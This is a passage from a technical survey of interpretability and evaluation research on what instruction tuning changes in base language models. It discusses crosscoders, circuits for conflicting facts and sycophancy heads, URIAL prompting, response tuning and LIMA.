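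$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

The strength $f_j(x)$ of feature $j$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction $d_j$. If a feature is useful only for rebuilding the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The usual measure is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right),$$

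which is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Features above 0.9 count as "chat-only". Early work found many of them, and it was natural to suppose that tuning had created these concepts.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of these features were artifacts of the method. A standard crosscoder minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to $f_j(x)\,(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, which keeps few features active. This penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways.

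Minder and colleagues call the first *complete shrinkage*. In a simplified case, one feature of strength 1 contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. If the crosscoder stores a direction of length $n$ for a contribution of length $a$, its loss is $(a - n)^2 + \lambda n$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty on length. The loss is lowest at $n = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, the crosscoder stores a length of 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature then counts as chat-only, although its contribution in the base model is a fifth as long as in the chat model.

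The other artefact is *latent decoupling*. The crosscoder can store a shared concept as one feature with a direction for each model, or as two features, one for each model. If the directions have length 1, the penalty is $2f$ for both options, so it does not favour the shared version. The researchers found pairs of a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature that pointed in exactly the same direction.

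To detect both artefacts, they took each chat-only feature and looked for the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

They did the same for the chat model and divided the base model's result by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also fitted the feature separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage, and to the part it had reconstructed, to detect decoupling.

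The test used a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the standard crosscoder failed the test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. Storing a concept twice therefore uses two of those places instead of one. This crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of them passed the test.

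Minder and colleagues next tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the chat-side contribution of a group of features to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Over the second to tenth tokens of each response, adding the most chat-specific half of the selected BatchTopK features removed 50% of the gap between the models, compared with 6% for the other half.

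Using every feature in the crosscoder's dictionary closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it could. The method therefore describes the start of a chat model's response better than the rest.

The surviving features are easy to interpret. One is active on questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Another responds to false statements by the user, and others to jokes, requests for a summary, or the length the user asked for. Several concern refusal and have different triggers. For example, one responds to an insulting generalisation about French people but not to a question about building a bomb.

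About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the chat template's markers. Using the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else closed at least as much of the gap as using the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of what tuning adds therefore seems to occur at tokens that are rare or absent in pretraining.

Still, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder does not show whether tuning created a feature or made an existing one active in new places. For example, a base model could have a direction for dangerous requests that is active in crime fiction. If tuning made it active at the marker before a response, a crosscoder could classify it as chat-specific there. The released chat model they studied had also been through preference tuning, so the refusal features in particular may not come from supervised tuning.

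Later designs put more emphasis on finding differences between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some dictionary features for each model and fixes the other model's direction for those features at zero. This makes them exclusive by construction, so showing that the other model lacks the concept still requires a test like Minder and colleagues'. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tried several designs on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow, known behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature responsible for the behaviour in at most five of the ten, while the paper's own design, which also reserves space for differences, found one in all ten. Failing to find a new feature is therefore weak evidence that tuning did not produce one.

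### The circuit for conflicting facts

Other researchers start from one task and look for its *circuit*, the set of components and connections that carries it out. Pandere and colleagues studied conflicts between the prompt and a model's stored knowledge. A typical prompt contains the false statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the sentence up to the name of the sport. The model can complete it from the prompt or from its stored knowledge. Earlier work had traced this choice to a few attention heads in the later layers. Context heads promote the answer in the prompt, and memory heads promote the stored answer.

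The study compared base and tuned models from three families on 764 to 870 such prompts and asked whether tuning *rewires* the circuit, so that different heads matter, or *gates* it, so that the same heads matter to a different degree. It used five methods:

- A gradient calculation estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the two answers.
- A similar calculation ranked the connections between components.
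- A role score placed each head between pure memory ($-1$) and pure context ($+1$).
- Path patching replaced signals from the leading heads and recorded the effect on the answer.
- Ablation suppressed or amplified the leading heads and counted how often the model then followed the prompt.

The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. If two top-ten lists share nine heads, the index is 9/11, or 0.82. If they share seven, it is 7/13, or 0.54. Before the analysis, the researchers set 0.6 as the minimum for high overlap and 0.3 as the maximum for rewiring. The head overlap in the table is the average of the figures for context heads and memory heads, and the last four columns show how often each model followed the false claim.

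| Family | Head overlap | Connection overlap | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Full passage, base | Full passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The overlap between heads is far above chance, since two random top-ten lists would rarely overlap by more than 0.05. Only two or three heads in each family switched between the memory and context roles. The conclusion is less certain for Qwen, because its memory heads overlap by 0.54, below the study's own threshold, and its two versions share only 28 of their top 50 connections. The overlap between connections also depends on how many are compared. It is 0.67 in every family for the top ten and between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top thousand.

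Suppressing the five leading context heads cut the base models' rate of following the prompt by 31 points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. Suppressing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the circuit is real. The five methods are not fully independent, though, because path patching and ablation examined only the heads that the gradient calculation had already selected.

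The tuned models followed a short false statement much less often than the base models did, and relied more on stored knowledge. This may seem surprising, since instruction tuning is meant to make a model do as the user says. When longer passages made the same false claim with supporting detail, both the base and tuned models nearly always followed them. Pandere and colleagues attribute this to the passages' coherence. But the passages also repeated the false answer three to five times and ended in a question-and-answer layout, so repetition or layout may explain part of the effect.

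It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from the circuit identified in the study. If stronger memory heads were the whole explanation, suppressing the leading ones in the tuned models should bring back much of the lost tendency to follow the prompt. Suppressing them recovered 4 of the 41 points lost in Llama, 15 of the 43 in Qwen and 25 of the 50 in Gemma. These numbers are only a rough guide, because suppressing five heads does not exactly reverse tuning. The study gives stronger evidence that the circuit survived tuning than that reweighting it caused the new behaviour.

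### Heads for tasks and for the user's opinion

Two other studies from 2026 found mostly the same heads before and after tuning. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output describes the task. They converted each head's output directly into scores for every word in the vocabulary. For a prompt that asks for the antonym of "push", the highest-scoring words from some heads include "opposite" and "reverse". They counted a head if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its ten highest-scoring words described the task. The study covered 17 simple tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words.

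The researchers could improve a model's answers by strengthening these heads. In tuned Llama 3.1 8B, on average 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples of it, which suggests that instruction following and in-context learning share some mechanisms. They then compared base and tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The base models had fewer such heads for most tasks, but the heads were in largely the same places and had comparable effects on the answers. The extra heads in tuned models may not be new, because a head whose output named the task in 8% of prompts before tuning and 12% afterwards would pass the cutoff for being counted only after tuning.

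Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied why a model gives up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they found two groups of heads. *Opinion heads*, in the first 17 layers, carry the answer the user prefers. *Answer-retrieval heads*, in the later layers, bring forward whichever answer the model gives. To measure a head's effect, they replaced its output with its output from a run without the user's opinion, then scored how far the model moved back towards its original answer, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full return).

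The base model has both groups. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads are the same before and after tuning. The retrieval heads have an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the tuned one. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads average 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This is the clearest example of reweighting in these studies, because one group of heads roughly doubled in strength while the other barely changed.

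The size of the increase is less certain. Choosing the heads that are strongest in the tuned model makes the increase look bigger. Across all the early heads, each one-unit rise in a head's effect in the base model corresponded to a rise of about 1.33 in the tuned model. The tuned model also received its chat template while the base model received plain text, so the difference in format may explain part of the increase.

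This does not necessarily contradict Pandere and colleagues, whose tuned models resisted false statements more than their base models did. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the model does give in and measured which heads are responsible, so their comparison does not show how often base and tuned models give in. The two experiments also present the false statement differently, one as a sentence in plain text and the other as part of a user's message.

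### How far the evidence generalises

According to Pandere and colleagues, two earlier comparisons gave similar results for other tasks. Prakash and others found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking the things a text mentions. Wang and others found that the same components mattered for arithmetic before and after fine-tuning, although the connections between them shifted. Several research groups, using different methods and model families, have thus found that components are largely preserved. The finding seems fairly reliable for short factual answers in models of up to about 9 billion parameters.

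The choice of tasks limits how far these findings generalize. To compare two circuits, researchers need a task that both models can do, so they tend to exclude tasks that only the tuned model can do. Most answers were also a single word or letter. None of these comparisons traces how a model plans a long response, keeps to a word limit, or checks its own calculation, and a new mechanism would be most likely in those cases.

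Pandere and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of each model the same plain text, without a chat template. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests the tuned models outside their normal use. Minder and colleagues found that a large share of the difference between base and chat models occurs at the template's markers, so a comparison without those markers may miss much of what tuning changed and overstate how well tuning preserves the circuit.

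There is also no clear standard for how much overlap to expect. Since the weights change by only a percent or two, many heads will probably keep their roles after any short training. High overlap would be stronger evidence that tuning preserves circuits if the same method gave low overlap in a model that had clearly learned something new, such as a language missing from its pretraining data. None of these studies includes such a comparison. Some of the preserved circuits may also have formed partly from instruction data in the base model's own training.

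### New behaviour from reweighted parts

Even if tuning only changes how strongly existing components act, the resulting behaviour can be new. Suppose a unit receives two signals, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and switches on when $w(a + b)$ is greater than 1. With $w = 1.2$, one signal is enough, so the unit computes "a or b". With $w = 0.7$, one signal gives 0.7 and two give 1.4, so the unit computes "a and b". If $a$ stands for a dangerous subject and $b$ for a request for instructions, the unit would trigger a refusal to any history question about explosives at $w = 1.2$, but not at $w = 0.7$.

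A real network has thousands of such thresholds in sequence, and a change in one layer alters what the next layers receive. Describing the mechanism as "gating" therefore doesn't limit how different the output can be. It also doesn't establish whether the base model could already produce the behaviour in a reasonable number of attempts, which can only be determined from its outputs. In Pandere and colleagues' Llama models, the base and tuned versions share nine of their ten leading context heads, yet the base version follows a one-sentence falsehood about two thirds of the time and the tuned version about a quarter of the time.

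## Getting instruction following with little or no instruction tuning

To test whether base models can already follow instructions, several research groups have replaced instruction tuning with something much smaller, such as a prompt, an incomplete training set or a few hand-written rules. They all argue that if a base model follows instructions after a change that could hardly have taught it how, it must already have had the ability.

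The argument depends on what the model could have learned from the change. If a base model writes a recipe for tiramisu after a prompt with three questions and answers about other subjects, it must have learned the recipe in pretraining. But the prompt does show the model that answers follow questions, as well as their length and tone.

### Prompting with three examples

Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens called URIAL. It begins with a system prompt, a general description of conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Three questions follow, each with an answer: how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. The first answer is a refusal with suggested alternatives. The other two open with a greeting, give a numbered list and close politely.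 The user's question comes last, and the base model continues the text.

The test used the same 1,000 prompts as the token comparison. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200 for safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | Question only | URIAL | Tuned version |
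|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

All the tuned versions except Mistral's had been through preference tuning. URIAL changes no weights and contains nothing about most of the test questions, so the knowledge in these answers came from pretraining.

The models did learn a style from the prompt, however. With ordinary examples, which also pair questions with answers, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18. Its answers averaged 87 words, compared with 200 under URIAL. About a third of URIAL's advantage over ordinary examples comes from the safety score, which rose from 1.97 to 4.29, and one of URIAL's three examples is a refusal. The exact examples seem to matter less, since a different set of three gave Mistral-7B a score of 4.64.

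Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL for everything. They noted that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

### Tests on newer models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) wrote the main reply, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

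| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned model only on first answers from Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, the two models on which it had also won in the original study. That early success was partly due to the weakness of Mistral's first tuned model. The next version scored 8.06 on first answers, while URIAL scored 6.99 on the matching base model. *RIDE* (2025) later reported that a base model with restyled examples beat its tuned counterpart on three datasets, but that counterpart was again Mistral's first tuned version.

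The Llama 3 and GPT-4 chat models had also been through preference tuning, so their results don't show that prompting is worse than supervised tuning alone. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison with SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality pairs. They compared putting some of the pairs in a base model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same number of pairs.

For Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting with examples and training on them gave almost identical first-answer scores up to 50 examples. Beyond that, more training examples kept improving the model, while adding examples to the prompt had stopped helping after 10 to 30. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. A small amount of supervised tuning may therefore add little to what a prompt can do on single questions.

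Fine-tuned models, however, handled follow-up questions better than prompted ones, although no SkillMix example contains a follow-up. Adding more single-question examples to the prompt made second answers worse, eventually below the base model's own level. When Zhao and colleagues added a second question and answer to each URIAL example, Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, closing a little under half of the gap to the tuned version's 7.73.

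How the program picks tokens also matters. URIAL's standard settings penalize tokens that have already appeared, then always take the most probable token. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 for URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the settings, while the tuned model's score barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that tuning concentrates the next-token distribution.

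Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, returned to the original 1,000 prompts with newer models. Their averages leave out safety.

| Model | Question only | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

The tuned Llama models had been through preference tuning and the tuned EuroLLM models had not. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that this may explain why Llama's gap is so much wider. It can explain only part of the difference, because preference tuning cannot have affected the base models' scores. Among the larger models, the tuned EuroLLM scored 0.33 points lower than the tuned Llama, but the prompted EuroLLM base model scored 0.42 points higher than the prompted Llama base model.

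URIAL worked less well on small models and in other languages. In 13.4% of cases, the smallest Llama either failed to stop or wrote code nobody had asked for. A version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Basque scored 3.99 with a Basque URIAL prompt and 4.57 after tuning.

### Hints from the tuned model's own answer

Lake and colleagues asked whether a base model could reproduce a tuned model's particular answers. They reasoned that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out. For each question, they took one answer from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, sampled five from the base model, and measured the overlap in word stems. They tried several prompts, including one with a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question.

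The table shows the results on the disputed questions from their study of diversity. The last row compares the chat model's answers with each other.

| Prompt for the base model | Closest of five answers | Average of five answers | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.21 |
| URIAL | 0.24 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| URIAL's questions with the chat model's answers | 0.26 | 0.22 | 4.29 |
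| The same, with summaries | 0.31 | 0.25 | 4.38 |
| *Chat model* | – | 0.36 | 4.78 |

On the open-ended questions from LIMA, the base model reached an overlap of 0.33 with the best prompts, compared with 0.34 for the chat model. Lake and colleagues conclude that prompting can recover the tuned model's behaviour. But they compare the *closest* of five base answers with the chat model's *average* overlap. This can show whether the base model sometimes writes such an answer, but not whether it usually does. On the disputed questions, the average is 0.25 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model.

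The summaries also reveal much of each answer, because GPT-4 wrote them from the answers that the base model was supposed to reproduce. In the renewable energy example, the summary names all ten energy sources in the chat model's answer, in the same order. A base model that follows this pattern only has to expand the summary of the new answer, so the test doesn't show that it would have chosen the same points on its own.

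Still, most of the improvement came without the summaries. URIAL alone raised the closest overlap from 0.11 to 0.24, and adding summaries to the chat model's examples raised it by only 0.05. Lake and colleagues could have estimated how much of that 0.05 came from copying by measuring the overlap between each summary and the answer it summarized.

### Training on answers without questions

An example pairs a question with an answer, and either part could be what helps the model. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the contents of URIAL's three examples. The table gives first-answer scores on MT-Bench. (The Mistral score without examples differs slightly from the earlier 6.61 because GPT-4's scores vary between runs.)

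| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers matched to the wrong questions | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Examples with only answers worked almost as well as correct question-answer pairs, so the models gained little from the pairing. They did use it, though, because mismatched pairs scored lower than using no examples. The pairing became more useful as the number of examples grew. With six examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with correct pairs and 6.98 with answers alone.

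Hewitt and colleagues applied the same idea to training. In what they call *response tuning*, they trained the model to predict LIMA's 1,030 responses with every instruction replaced by an empty string. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with the same model tuned on instruction-response pairs, and response-tuned OLMo-7B won 43.7%, far above the base models' 2.4% and 4.7%.

Response tuning can teach whatever good answers have in common, including their tone, layout and length, and when to stop. It could also teach something about questions if the answers repeat them. Using GPT-4, Hewitt and colleagues identified 99 of the 1,030 responses as beginning by rephrasing the instruction. After they had those openings removed, response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of the time.

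They explain the result with a property that they call the *response ranking capability*. Take two instruction-response pairs at random, $(u, y)$ and $(u', y')$. The model has the capability for this combination if

$$p_\theta(y \mid u) > p_\theta(y' \mid u),$$

so that the right response to $u$ is more probable than a response to some other instruction.

A model can pass this test and still not follow instructions. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives one such recipe a probability of $10^{-40}$, a travel itinerary $10^{-60}$, and a list of further requests $10^{-10}$. The model ranks the recipe above the itinerary but is far more likely to produce the list. If response tuning makes both assistant-style answers $10^{35}$ times as probable, the recipe rises to $10^{-5}$ and the itinerary to $10^{-25}$. The recipe is now the most probable of the three, although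 the tuning never paired recipes with requests for them.

Instruction tuning did not improve how often two models ranked the right response higher on pairs from the Alpaca dataset. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B, the rates were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. Guessing would give 50%.

The test is easy in one way, because the wrong response is usually about a different subject. A model can pass by learning that text about tiramisu tends to follow the word "tiramisu". Length also affects the result, since a long response has a lower probability than a short one, other things being equal. A harder version would compare two responses of similar length on the same subject, only one of which follows the instruction.

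*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) independently tested response tuning on newer models. Three students judged answers to 805 instructions and found 5% of the base Llama-3.1-8B's answers acceptable. The table shows the percentage judged acceptable after training on three datasets.

| Training data | Responses only | Full pairs |
|---|---|---|
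| Alpaca (52,000 pairs) | 97% | 99% |
| Dolly (15,000 pairs) | 87% | 96% |
| LIMA (1,000 pairs) | 87% | 93% |

These results make it less likely that the first finding came from the automatic judge or from the older models. But an answer can be acceptable even if it misses part of a request. An and colleagues therefore also used InFoBench, which breaks each instruction into requirements and counts how many the answer meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on full Alpaca pairs and 69% after training on the Alpaca responses only. One instruction asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

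Response-tuned models also learned to refuse unsafe requests. To train them, An and colleagues added 100 to 500 refusals to the training responses, without the requests that had prompted them. The models refused almost as often as models trained on requests paired with refusals, although they needed more examples. Each refusal included an explanation of which safety rule applied, so the models could learn something from it about which requests to refuse.

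The training text doesn't even have to consist of answers. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news excerpts, and the model then responded appropriately to a range of instructions. But GPT-4o had first edited the excerpts for readability and tone, which may have given them some of a chatbot's style. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024), Xie, Syu and Lee report a similar effect in Llama and Mistral models of up to 70 billion parameters, using data that they had checked for instruction-related content.

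### Training on a single task

If a model only needs to learn what good answers look like, training it on answers that would be wrong for most questions should not help. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training on complete instruction-response pairs from one narrow task at a time. The table shows win rates against the same model tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
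|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code from short requests | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Solutions to school mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from the names of dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Four of the five tasks produced a large improvement. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose, and the one trained on code gave an explanation. The model trained on mathematics kept its training format on similar problems. On most other questions it wrote a normal answer, but often ended with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions did.

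The model trained on chess was the exception, answering the question about state names with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways, so the model learns to produce those openings with near certainty. The input may also matter, because a pair of player ratings looks nothing like a request, while the other four tasks start from a question, a command or at least the name of the thing wanted. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

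Unlike response tuning, these datasets teach the model that a response should match its input, but only for one kind of input. The model must therefore get the knowledge and form of its other answers from pretraining. These answers were often poor. For example, one model falsely attributed Kentucky's name to a "Col. James Kent".

The win rates also depend on a fairly weak comparison model, which has 7 billion parameters and was tuned on about a thousand examples. Against AlpacaEval 2's standard reference model, Zhao and colleagues measured win rates of only 7% to 8% for URIAL on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The poetry-trained model's 23% win rate against the LIMA-tuned model is clearly a change from 2.4%, but it doesn't show that the poetry-trained model is a good assistant.

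### Three hand-written rules

Lin and colleagues' token rankings suggested that tuning changes few of a model's top token choices. Hewitt and colleagues point out that working out *which* choices to change is still not simple, so they tried to produce instruction following in Llama-2-7B with three rules and no training.

The rules give each token $w$ a score $r(w, x)$, which depends on the text so far, $x$. A softmax turns the scores into a probability distribution, $p_{\text{rules}}$, and the program multiplies it by the base model's distribution:

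$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. In practice, a score of $r$ multiplies a token's probability by $e^r$ before this final adjustment. A token must be reasonably probable under *both* distributions to come out on top. If the program averaged the two distributions instead, a high probability under either one could be enough.

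The rules are:

- *End the response.* The end-of-sequence token's score rises steadily with length, from 0 at the start to 15 at 250 tokens. After 100 tokens its score is 6, which makes ending the response about 400 times as probable as before.
- *Change 15 fixed tokens.* The left angle bracket, which can begin another template marker, gets −4. "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because the base model often used such words to refuse harmless requests. Markdown symbols, line breaks and the exclamation mark get +1.
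- *Avoid repetition.* Every token that has already appeared gets −1.5, which cuts its probability to about a fifth.

Here is how the second rule could change the first token of a response, with invented base probabilities for a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Base probability | Score | Multiplier | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left angle bracket | 0.60 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| I | 0.25 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
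| The | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| # | 0.05 | +1 | 2.718 | 0.55 |

The base model would most likely have begun a new marker here. With the rule, it starts a heading or a sentence instead.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its LIMA-tuned version, about as many as it did after training on mathematics or poems. It won 10.4% without the rule for ending responses, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 16.3% without the 15 token changes.

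The rules contain no facts and describe no task, so this is the clearest case of a change that could not have taught the model how to answer. But Hewitt and colleagues did build some knowledge into the rules. They adjusted them on a separate set of 56 instructions, and the rules block specific failures of base models. In their published code, the repetition penalty also covers the words of the user's instruction, which discourages the model from repeating the question. When these failures are blocked, the model gives answers that the base model could already produce.

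Those answers were still much worse than the tuned model's, which won about three quarters of the comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues print three examples without selecting the best ones, and they consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. The rules make the same adjustments whether the user wants a poem or a proof, so they can't make the model more attentive to a particular request.

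### Where the ability came from

All these results would be less surprising if the base models had already trained on instruction data. An and colleagues argue that their models had seen little text in the chat template, because the untuned versions rarely gave a valid response. That rarity is weaker evidence against instruction data in other layouts, such as the one in Olmo 3's mid-training. Response tuning also worked in both studies on OLMo-7B, the base model with the cleaner training history, and this is better evidence.

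Ordinary web text also contains many requests followed by answers. An and colleagues suggest that models could learn to handle instructions from question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange, a common source of pretraining data. If so, pretraining taught the base model to answer questions, but mostly in contexts that look like a forum thread. A prompt, a set of answers or a few rules can then make that behaviour more likely in a chat.

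These experiments give much less evidence about solving difficult problems, because most of them measured how good an answer looked to a judge. An and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K math problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The base model solved 55.7%. After training on Alpaca, it solved 51.0% when trained on instruction-response pairs and 43.6% when trained on responses alone, though people found nearly all of both trained models' answers to general requests acceptable.

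## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

Much of this research set out to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for turning a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They infer that a "rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

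### The LIMA experiment

To test the third claim, Zhou and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They wanted the requests to cover many subjects and the responses to share one style, that of a helpful assistant.

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 |
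| wikiHow articles | 200 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 |
| Requests and answers by the researchers | 200 |
| An existing collection of language tasks | 50 |

The examples came to about 750,000 tokens. The researchers filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They also wrote 13 responses that fully or partly refuse harmful requests.

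As training went on, the model became worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, while ChatGPT's ratings of the model's responses rose. The researchers therefore ignored the usual loss measure and chose a checkpoint by hand, using 50 extra prompts.

The main test used 300 new prompts, 230 from a second group of the researchers and 70 from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers saw one response from the tuned model, also called LIMA, and one from another model. They chose the better response or said that neither was significantly better. The shares in the table come from *MetaAI* (Nardo, 2023), an early critical forum post that lists them for each comparison.

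| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Only the Alpaca row compares models with the same base, because Alpaca 65B is the same LLaMA tuned on 52,000 examples. A language model generated those examples, so the row compares a small hand-picked set with a large machine-generated one and doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples. In the other rows, the rival had a different base model, so a win or a loss could come from pretraining as easily as from tuning.

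Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They judged that 44 met the request and 25 were excellent. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 16 responses met the request.

A separate experiment tested whether adding more examples, by itself, improves responses. The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasingly large samples of quality-filtered Stack Exchange answers, and ChatGPT rated the model's responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The ratings did not improve, even with 16 times as much data. Removing the quality filter while keeping the number of examples at 2,000 lowered the ratings by about half a point.

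In the Stack Exchange experiment, adding more examples of the same quality neither improved nor worsened the results. People often draw a stronger conclusion from LIMA. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, compares the method to a student who learns more from a few good examples than from hundreds of poor ones, and credits the smaller dataset with better generalisation. The comparison is fair about quality, but no small set in the experiment beat a larger one of the same quality.

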